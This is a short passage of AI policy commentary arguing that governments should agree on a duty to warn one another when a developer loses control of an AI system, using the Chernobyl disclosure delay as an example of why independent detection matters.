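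No international body for AI has the standing that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 1986, but governments could agree now on a narrow duty to warn one another when a developer loses control of a system. Chernobyl shows why they would also need their own means of detecting such a loss of control. The Soviet Union admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish power station measured the radiation.
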